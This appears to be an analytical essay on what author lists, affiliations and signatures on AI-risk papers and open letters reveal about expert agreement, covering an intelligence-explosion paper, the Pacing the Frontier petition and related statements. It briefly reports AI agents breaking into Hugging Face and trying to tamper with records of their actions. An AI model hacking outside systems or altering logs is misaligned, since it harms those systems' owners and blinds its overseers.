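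Several things could stop this loop. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, and a single training run can take three months or more. To assess the first problem, the paper uses a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*. Suppose AI does all the research, so that research capacity grows in step with the quality of the software. Progress then speeds up if *r* is above 1, because capacity grows faster than the remaining problems get harder, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

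A 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then AI would be making a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks.

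This result is fragile. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range for *r* extends below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains credited to software may have come from hardware. The little evidence available suggests that no explosion would happen if experiments had to grow as fast as the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues report all of this, partly in the endnotes and supplement. They conclude that an explosion is possible and that the stakes are high enough to prepare for one.

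Someone who put the chance of an intelligence explosion at one in ten could accept that conclusion. The authors commit to more in their forecast about automation, where they expect AI to take over most of this research in the next few years.

### The names and the notes

The first institution listed is a university for 13 authors, a think tank or other organisation for six, and a company for three. Two of the academics also had company posts. Anton Korinek lists Anthropic after the University of Virginia. Dawn Song lists only Berkeley, but Stan (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal* in *The window for action may close*, reported that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research. A reader who saw only the paper would take Song's support for new rules as an academic's, although some of those rules could apply to Meta.

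Nobody appears under Google DeepMind, which had eleven authors on the 2025 paper. It isn't clear whether the organisers invited anyone from there.

Asterisks mark the first and last authors, Alan Chan of GovAI and Sören Mindermann of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, which released the paper. Chan and Mindermann probably led the work. Mindermann was also last author, with an asterisk, on "Managing extreme AI risks". The acknowledgements list people who helped with feedback, figures and a Chinese translation, but not what each of the 22 authors did, which proposals each one supports or what financial interests they have. Anson Ho, who is thanked there, may have contributed more to the argument than some of the authors, since the main calculation depends on his estimates of *r*.

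Stan also reported that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. This works like an affiliation disclaimer, but it is less convincing for a chief scientist or cofounder than for a junior researcher, because company leaders help decide what their companies do. Writing in a personal capacity also doesn't show how much of the text each author agrees with.

The authors were not a representative sample of the field. The paper cites work on automating AI research by eight of them. Seven had coauthored "Managing extreme AI risks", and three more had worked on the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Chan and colleagues cite both documents to support the claim that losing control of AI could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. The citations are reasonable, but ten of the 22 authors are partly citing their own work.

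### What the proposals would require of the companies

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to urgently find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. The first two measures could impose obligations on the coauthors' employers.

GovAI, where Chan works, published a summary of the paper under the same title, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The summary names many of the coauthors but is often firmer than the paper. This table compares the two on five proposals.

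| Proposal | Wording in the paper | Wording in GovAI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report how much of their research AI does, and how fast AI is progressing | Policymakers "should consider requiring" it | "Requiring these companies to report key indicators" |
| Outside auditors work inside companies | Policymakers "could require" it | "Supervising frontier AI companies through embedded auditors" |
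| A limit on how much AI can improve in a given period | Policymakers "should consider" it | "Setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" |
| A way to pause particular research work in data centres | Policymakers "should consider" developing options | "Building the option to shut them down if needed" |
| Isolated computer systems for automated research | Policymakers "should consider" requiring them for certain tests and uses | Requiring that AI R&D take place in them, with no such restriction |

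GovAI presents these only as examples of how to pursue the priorities. But a minister who read only the summary could think that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted a speed limit on AI, when the paper shows only that he was willing to have governments consider one.

The softer wording has some justification. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow every company except one it favours, and that delaying AI also delays its benefits. They don't propose a number for the limit on improvement or settle which companies the strictest rules should cover. Still, they state their three general aims firmly but use "consider" or "could" for every measure that would burden a company. "Managing extreme AI risks", which had almost no company employees among its authors, was firmer about licensing.

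Some of the proposals would also change little at the coauthors' companies. Eleven days before the paper came out, Anthropic said it planned to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. OpenAI's representatives had recently told reporters that AI companies needed independent auditors. The limit on improvement would be a far bigger sacrifice for either company.

Pachocki went further in an essay of his own that September. According to 杨 in *AI面临失控？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, he wrote that he hoped voluntary slowing would become normal in the industry until companies shared safety standards. The essay is better evidence of what he believes than his name on a paper with 22 authors.

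### What company coauthors can add

The paper's most striking figures come from Anthropic, where the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These figures were already public, so Clark did not need to supply them from inside the company. The paper took them from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the technology site Engadget reported the 26% figure on 17 September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

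The other company figures were public too. Anthropic's statement that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026 comes from *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote for Anthropic in June. The quotations from OpenAI and Google about their use of AI come from a report published in May by METR, an independent research organisation. Clark therefore helped make some of the evidence public as an Anthropic employee, which he could have done without being an author of this paper.

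The gap is clearest in the estimate of how many AI researchers a company could run. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one frontier developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. They divide the amount of text OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the amount a model needs to do one day of a researcher's work. They took the method from work that outside researchers published in 2025, and the second number from a public benchmark. The result ranges from 2 million to 200 million. OpenAI's chief scientist could presumably have narrowed that range, but the company may regard the real numbers as secret.

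Chan and colleagues write that much of the data policymakers need exists only inside the companies. To estimate *r* properly, for example, researchers would need to know how companies divide their R&D spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Although five of the coauthors had company posts, they ask governments to obtain this information.

Insiders can help in ways a reference list doesn't show. Pachocki or Clark could have told the lead authors that a claim was out of date or a proposal wouldn't work. They can also vouch for the general picture, because a chief scientist would probably not put his name to automation figures he thought misleading. But Clark's own forecast doesn't seem to depend on confidential information. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that publicly available information had led him to put the chance of AI R&D without any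 human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

Outsiders with access learned more, though they could not publish all of it. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. AP (2026) reported the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

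METR was allowed to disclose these redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so its readers know roughly what is missing. The paper by Chan and colleagues has no such disclosure, so readers can't tell whether Clark or Pachocki offered anything that a lawyer later removed, or whether the two men only read a draft.

### "We can't trust them completely"

The day after the paper came out, Chan and his coauthor Sam Manning, also of GovAI, held a briefing for reporters in Washington. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Chan on the AI companies: "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models." Chan said that models in use inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the tests companies publish before a release might not reflect how they had been using the model.

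In the paper, Chan and colleagues write more mildly that some companies voluntarily track how much of their research AI does, but that the reporting is "incomplete and uneven". Both this sentence and Chan's remark support mandatory reporting, which governments need if they can't rely on voluntary reports. Chan questions the companies' candor only in the remark, and two of the companies he was talking about employ coauthors of the paper.

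The authors may not have disagreed. Anthropic and OpenAI had both acknowledged that safeguards were off during tests in which their AI systems broke into other companies. Anthropic was inviting evaluators in, so Clark might well agree that nobody should have to take the company's word for its safety. He might also think Chan's comment unfair. The paper is consistent with both possibilities, because the authors could all support outside checks without settling how far the companies deserve trust.

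Chan's remark is somewhat at odds with the paper's evidence, much of which comes from figures the companies reported about themselves. He was talking about safety, and companies have different reasons to distort safety results than productivity figures. But a company that sells AI for writing code benefits if people believe that AI writes most of the company's own code. METR's later assessment therefore matters more for the paper's argument than another famous coauthor would have.

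### How the press described the group

Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported a warning from researchers and policy leaders, "including at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft". Olson also reported that the authors thought an explosion far from certain, and listed what could prevent one. Bloomberg put more weight on the employers, reporting that executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had jointly urged policymakers to act, according to IT之家's *20余名行业领袖示警“智能爆炸”，Anthropic、OpenAI高管呼吁关注AI自我改进* (2026). Meta was on that list because of Song's job there, which Song's entry on the paper leaves out.

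Coverage of the paper gave Hinton more credit than his place on the author list suggests. He is fifth of the 22 authors, but a caption in Gioino's article called the work "Geoffrey Hinton's paper". The headline of 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* presented it as Hinton's first paper on AI that improves itself, and 董 described it as a warning signed jointly by 22 top AI scientists. Several of the 22 aren't AI scientists, including Hilary Greaves, a philosopher, and Korinek, an economist.

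### What 25 researchers said in private

A year earlier, Field, Douglas and Krueger had asked researchers about the same subject, and they reported the answers without names in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, each for 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five came from non-profits, a startup and big technology companies.

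The team found seven people through papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" (AI improving its own ability to improve). Eight came from conference workshops, and the other ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier participants. The interviewers specifically asked for names of people who might disagree. This method is more open than inviting colleagues to join a paper, but the sample still isn't random. Most people who declined presumably had no strong reason to talk about the subject.

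The interviewers asked 14 main questions, including how AI would speed up AI research, whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, and whether companies would release such systems or keep them for themselves. They also asked how the risks compared with other risks from AI, and which "red lines" should trigger a major response from companies or governments.

Twenty of the 25 participants identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Eighteen said it would worsen other dangers by bringing them forward. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself. Concern was probably higher in this group than in the whole field, because some participants had already published on the subject and all had agreed to discuss it at length. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted participants'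 positions for the charts, so small differences in the counts mean little.

Company and university researchers differed most on how hard the remaining steps would be. Frontier lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as getting AI to recognise a really original idea. All the frontier lab employees said colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and some said their leaders encouraged it. One doctoral student said an academic who raised the subject risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

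Participants had competing explanations for this. Lab researchers thought they had seen the progress more closely. Some participants pointed out that labs attract believers in the first place, and more sceptical ones said that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

Given the interviews, the presence of 13 university authors on the 2026 paper may not mean that universities and companies now agree. Hinton and Bengio had been warning about advanced AI for years, and they can't speak for the academics who told Field and colleagues that they expected major obstacles. Opinions may also have changed since the interviews, because much of the evidence Chan and colleagues cite dates from 2026.

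The participants disagreed about red lines, but almost all favoured more transparency. Some thought a precise limit would miss the real danger and a vague one would be impossible to enforce. Chan and colleagues also put transparency first. If the paper's 22 authors were at all like the 25 participants, most of them probably support compulsory reporting, and the softer wording on limits may hide disagreement.

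### Researchers who expect something slower

Naam (2026) published a sceptic's view of the idea, *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the day before the paper came out. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagreed more moderately that November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, and they take automated AI research seriously. But they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence, and they expect how fast people and organisations change to matter more than what AI can do.

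They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. This gap is probably the most important point of disagreement. Training a model gives fast, measurable feedback, so AI might become superb at it while improving slowly in areas such as biology, where experiments take time. Chan and colleagues recognise this possibility and call the question of how widely training with such feedback works "key". They also admit that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology as a whole.

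So the two groups accept many of the same facts but differ on which possibility deserves the most attention. Kapoor and his coauthors call society's resilience the most neglected defence, whereas Chan and colleagues put adaptation third, after visibility and constraint. Kapoor and Narayanan had worked on the *International AI Safety Report* alongside several of the 22 authors, so the organisers knew of them, but nobody seems to have reported whether they were invited. Worry about speed extends well beyond the 22. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

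### Self-interest or a warning against interest

Some critics think companies profit from warnings like this one. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the Associated Press asked on 27 September what the two companies had to gain from describing their own products as dangerous. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may pay more for a technology so powerful that it worries its makers. According to 杨, investors had also put $650 million into one startup working on AI that improves itself.

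The companies might also want rules that suit them. Anthropic already publishes the kind of figures that Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring, so a reporting law would be less of a burden on it than on a competitor that publishes nothing. A limit on how fast AI can improve could help whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect, since competitors would find it harder to overtake that company.

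Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, such as military AI systems that already kill people. Chan and colleagues cite her work on reducing the risk of conflict. They discuss how a country could turn a small military lead into a decisive one, but say little about weapons already in use. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

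The companies replied that their concern wasn't new. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been asking for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is more persuasive than a statement because idle computers cost money and competitors can use the time.

The paper also includes information that is unflattering to OpenAI. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Chan and colleagues also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish, and that success on benchmarks doesn't always make people more productive. All of this was public, but Pachocki agreed to include it in a paper with his name on it.

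A warning against the speaker's own interest is stronger evidence when the speaker risks more by giving it. Clark and Pachocki risked some embarrassment, and perhaps the annoyance of an administration that opposes new AI rules. They did not commit their companies to anything, and the proposals that could really hurt those companies are only for governments to "consider". Their coauthorship is therefore modest evidence that they take the danger seriously, and weaker evidence that they would accept a particular law. Support for a bill with a specific limit would be much stronger evidence, especially if the limit applied to their own companies first.

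Commercial motives explain least about the 17 authors with no reported company post. A think tank or university may gain attention from a dramatic paper, but it has no shares to sell, and Hinton had given similar warnings since leaving Google. Commercial motives may better explain which company employees could take part. If OpenAI or Anthropic had objected to the paper's message, Pachocki and Clark might have had to choose between the paper and their jobs, but there is no sign that either faced that choice.

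## Statements that ask only for a signature

Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and Dawn Song signed a much shorter text, *Pacing the Frontier*, two months before their paper on an intelligence explosion came out. It consists of a brief statement, a request to the US government and a long list of names, with no named authors, data or references. Signatures can be hard to interpret even though, unlike authorship, they don't imply a part in any research, because people sign texts that they partly disagree with, and organisers choose words that people with different views can all accept.

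### Why people signed the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter collected over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before publication, and their names made the letter credible.

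For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked some of these early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, plus nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some didn't think a pause was the right step. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

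They signed anyway to draw attention. Some hoped to reach regulators or the public, and Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Baeza-Yates expected it to have an impact because of who else had signed, so the early names helped attract later ones.

People who wanted opposite policies could also sign the same statement. James Koppel and Alessandro Perilli both signed a letter asking companies to stop what they were doing. Koppel, who trains software engineers, thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, while Perilli, who runs a research company, didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop.

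The study was a course paper without peer review, about three quarters of the emails led to no contribution, and MIT was over-represented. However, the interviewees read and approved how Struckman and Kupiec represented them, so the quotations are probably fair. They all agreed with the letter to some extent and thought AI development was moving too fast. A signature on the letter was therefore decent evidence that someone worried about the speed of AI development, but poor evidence that they supported the pause it requested.

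Some early signatures were also false. The Future of Life Institute now confirms each signature on its open letters by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its vetting team review the names it publishes. It marks a signature as "verified" only after a further step, such as contacting the person directly or finding a public declaration that they signed.

### One sentence about extinction

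In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to techyes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*, CAIS kept it short to avoid disagreement among signatories. CAIS also wanted to make it easier for people to voice such worries and see how many others shared them.

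Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head three frontier labs, signed the statement. They could hardly have signed the pause letter, which asked companies like theirs to stop training their next models. Because the statement was a single sentence, it also avoided the problem that Struckman and Kupiec had found, in which people signed without reading the whole text or despite disagreeing with almost every line.

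The sentence about extinction includes no probability, cause, date or remedy. Altman's signature doesn't show whether he thought the chance of extinction was 1% or 50%, or what he thought OpenAI should do about it. Making the risk of extinction a "global priority" could mean more safety research at OpenAI or a ban on its main business. Max Tegmark, the head of FLI, signed the same sentence shortly after calling for a pause.

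The signatures still had some value, because they put company leaders on record as taking extinction seriously, which they could not easily deny later. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies, lists the signatures of Amodei and three other Anthropic leaders among the evidence of how openly the company discusses extreme risks.

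CAIS did not publish every name it received. Someone helping the organisers explained on a forum that they had set a bar for publication because they thought the statement would carry more authority if every name met it. Signatories also had to confirm their signatures from work email addresses, and some complained about how long their names took to appear. The published list was therefore a selection of notable supporters, and its length is a poor measure of how many people agreed.

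### What "Pacing the Frontier" requested

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face. It is more specific than the extinction statement and much less demanding than the pause letter. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask any company to slow down, and they don't specify what the tools would be, when anyone should use them or who would decide.

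Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the statement's language "notably careful and slightly vague". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to slow down later, with third-party support.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* how the letter's wording had attracted so many people. The letter separates preparing to slow down from slowing down, uses "pace", a word with less history than "pause" or "shutdown", and doesn't spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be. People could therefore sign even if they thought it was too early to act or disagreed about the danger.

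Mowshowitz admired this, but Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the statement clause by clause. He thought the public was supposed to take "address emerging risks" as a reference to problems like the Hugging Face hack, while signatories could take it to mean AI that wipes out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought that was the right choice. If they are right about the ambiguity, the signatories agreed on a precaution without having to agree on what it was for.

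Some people soon linked the signatories to stronger demands than they had made. In *STATEMENT* (2026), released by his office a week after the letter was published, Congressman Josh Gottheimer called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI" and gave this as his reason for supporting the letter and its more than 1,300 signatories. Many of them may want mandatory rules, but they hadn't asked for any. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* described the petition as asking the government to help slow the release of the most advanced models, a request the signatories had carefully avoided making.

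### Who signed, and who stayed anonymous

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the total later grew to 1,386. A copy of the list from the first day shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The others came from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Thinking Machines. The signatories included several chief scientists, but also recruiters, sales staff and a content producer, so it would be wrong to describe them all as AI researchers.

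Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed by that evening. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough, and the Google count included people outside DeepMind. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy, worried about their jobs or never heard of the petition. Support was probably higher among senior people, since Mowshowitz noticed that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed.

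On the first day, 267 signatories (24%) signed anonymously, and the list gives only their employers. Anonymity lets people with more cautious managers be counted, but readers have to trust the organisers that these signatories exist and work where the list says. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) called the signatories "verified", though it isn't clear how the organisers checked them.

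A name on the list may differ from the name the person submitted. An OpenAI employee appears as "Roon", his online pseudonym. He wrote that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler".

### What the employers said

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive and several cofounders had signed, and that it had reached a similar conclusion in its own research the month before. OpenAI wrote that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

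Altman did not sign the petition, according to The Standard, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The 330 OpenAI employees who signed may have believed every word, and some wrote far stronger comments of their own. But OpenAI had helped word the text and publicly supported it, so their signatures don't show that the company lets staff back policies it dislikes.

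Meta is a better test. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zuckerberg also said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". He was not talking about the petition, and a person could support its request and still reject tight control. Still, Zhao, Song and 60 colleagues signed a petition that clearly didn't match their chief executive's message that day.

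Four days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive had rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting AI models that anyone can download, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI thus supported both open models and tools for pacing AI within a week. The two positions are compatible in principle, but controlling the pace of AI becomes much harder once people can download a powerful model. OpenAI could sign both letters without explaining how it would deal with that conflict.

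### What the comments add

Signatories could attach a comment in a personal capacity. By the time 1,386 people had signed, the site had 100 comments, which show how much the signatories' views varied.

| Signatory | Employer | Point made in the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Luke Bennett | Anthropic | There is "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down" |
| Micah Carroll | OpenAI | The world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban on AI development |
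| Francesca Surraco | Anthropic | Governments should bring in binding rules now |
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The current pace isn't dangerous yet, but the option to slow down is important |
| Dawn Song | Meta | Pacing is "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be necessary |
| Danny Sawyer | Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, but a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one |
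| Luke Drago | Thinking Machines | Many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands |
| Joshua Achiam | OpenAI | It isn't clear what form the tools should take, and they should not be excessive |
| Lauren Deason | Meta | The ability to pace AI needs a much clearer definition |

Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he opposed rules that favour established companies and did not trust governments with such powerful technology. Without the comments, readers could not have known that his support differed from Carroll's.

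Song's name appears on the September paper, which includes a proposal that governments consider limiting how fast AI can improve. Her July comment shows what would worry her about such a limit, which a reader could not have learned from the paper. She wanted any system to rest on measured risks and avoid "arbitrary thresholds".

John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who also endorsed the 2025 paper on monitoring AI reasoning, signed the statement to help create "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in different labs and countries saw that the others also wanted to slow down. For both, the statement's value lay in its list of names. Every added name makes a statement more useful for this purpose, although a research paper with 1,386 authors would be absurd.

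Still, about 93% of the signatories left no comment. Those who commented may have had unusually strong views or unusually permissive employers, so the table doesn't show how common each opinion was. Readers would have learned more if the organisers had used a short form with fixed questions, such as whether AI development should already slow down, and published the totals without naming anyone.

### Which requests company staff can sign

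*Pacing the Frontier* shows that hundreds of lab employees could support a policy request under their own names. This was easier because the request was addressed to a government, concerned tools that don't exist yet, and would affect all companies alike. It also didn't require any signatory to accuse an employer of wrongdoing, and two of the main employers approved.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought this was too easy on the companies. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote. The petition's answer is that any company or country that slows down alone will fall behind its competitors. That is plausible, but it excuses a junior engineer more than a chief executive like Amodei, who can change what Anthropic does.

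In a more confrontational letter from that February, *We Will Not Be Divided*, Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to refuse to let the US Department of War use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that they wanted the two companies to stand together after Anthropic had refused similar demands. Engadget counted over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and reported that the organisers had verified that all the signatories were current employees.

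About half of those people stayed anonymous, roughly twice the share on the first day of *Pacing the Frontier*. The difference makes sense if people are more afraid to sign when they want their own employer to give something up. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the letters differed in other ways. The February letter also opposed the US military, and some people may have feared the government more than their managers. A far larger share of its signatories also came from Google.

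A regulator who wants to know what lab employees would accept should look at what a text asks of their companies. By mid-September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman also said that he would follow Amodei in letting outside evaluators work inside his company, which outsiders can check by seeing whether the evaluators arrive. *Pacing the Frontier*, which Altman didn't sign, contains no promises that outsiders could check.

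### Opponents united against one company

On 18 November 2026, CAIS released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and quietly weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the statement appeared a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

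The first list had 92 names. They included Tegmark, Soares and the leaders of groups that campaign for a pause. But they also included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and advocates of open models such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS.

Agreement among opponents can be good evidence, because they are unlikely to share a bias. But they may also agree on a sentence because they understand it differently. The statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Someone who wants fewer rules could take this to mean rules that burden smaller competitors, and someone who wants a pause could take it to mean rules that are too weak. CAIS itself made the second complaint, that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Verdon's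 signature doesn't show that he wanted those bills to be stronger.

None of the 92 signatories is listed as a current employee of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. A few had worked at AI companies. Gretchen Krueger, one of five corresponding authors on the 2020 verifiable claims report, is listed as a former OpenAI researcher, and Igor Babuschkin as a cofounder of xAI. CAIS counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November, so some current lab employees may have signed later.

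Their absence from the first list is weak evidence of what they think of Anthropic. By signing, Anthropic's employees would have attacked their own company just before it sold shares, and employees elsewhere would have attacked a competitor, which their lawyers might have objected to. The organisers also may not have asked them to sign. Former staff are freer to speak, though some may have signed non-disparagement terms when they left.

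At least 16 of the 92 had also signed the extinction statement in 2023, alongside Amodei. They included Tegmark, Babuschkin, the law professor Laurence Tribe and Hendrycks, whose organisation ran both statements. They don't seem to have changed their minds about extinction. The 2023 sentence didn't address whether a company that takes the risk seriously should build the technology anyway, which was probably the most important disagreement among its signatories.

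### Evidence, argument and someone to ask

A signature on a statement has a clearer meaning than a name on most of the joint papers. All 1,386 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* support the same request, whereas the September paper lists 22 authors and many proposals without recording who supports which. Signatories also don't get credit for work they didn't do. *Pacing the Frontier* involved no experiments, so nobody could think that OpenAI's chief scientist ran them.

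But a reader who doubts a statement can do little more than disagree with it. *Pacing the Frontier* warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it, but gives no estimate and cites no study. Chan and colleagues made much the same claim in the September paper, but they showed how it depends on the returns to research effort and admitted that the data are weak. An economist who thinks they have the wrong value for *r* can explain why and work out what follows.

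Some signatories have explained why they signed. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, used his comment on the petition to link to an essay with his detailed views on slowing AI down, so readers can see what he meant by signing and argue with his reasons. Most signatories haven't written such an essay, and readers can't assume they would agree with his.

Readers also can't easily tell whom to ask about a mistake. A paper normally has a corresponding author, and arXiv holds every author responsible for the contents. *Pacing the Frontier* names no author, and the public knows that OpenAI influenced the wording only because Altman mentioned it. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that it had "joined" a coalition in signing the statement about Anthropic. But Constantin reported that CAIS had organised it, and the statement's website lists CAIS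 email addresses as contacts.

That statement makes factual accusations against a named company, so the missing details matter more. It doesn't specify which safety pledges Anthropic weakened. CAIS separately cited a change in February, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Readers can check that claim and decide whether "quietly" is fair. But the other 91 people on the first list signed only the statement, so none of them would have to correct an error in the details CAIS gave.

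## How much agreement a list of names can show

The 41 names on a paper can't alone show how many separate expert opinions they represent or how many other experts would agree. The authors may have formed their views together, the organisers may have invited only people who already agreed, and employers may have kept some supporters off the list. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how much each of these matters.

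### Authors who think alike

Suppose 41 people each estimate how often a safety test will miss a dangerous model. Averaging their estimates will cancel out most of their errors if those errors have unrelated causes, but it won't remove an error they all took from the same flawed study.

The effective number of opinions is the number of fully independent judgements whose average would be as reliable as the group's:

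n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n_eff is the effective number of opinions, n is the number of people, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

If each person's error has variance σ² (a measure of how widely errors spread), the average of n correlated judgements has variance (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), because each person's error is correlated with those of the n − 1 others. The average of m independent judgements has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula for the effective number.

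If the opinions of 41 authors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, they are equivalent to about 8.2 independent opinions, and at a correlation of 0.3 they are equivalent to about 3.2. These correlations are only illustrations, since nobody seems to have measured the real one for AI safety researchers.

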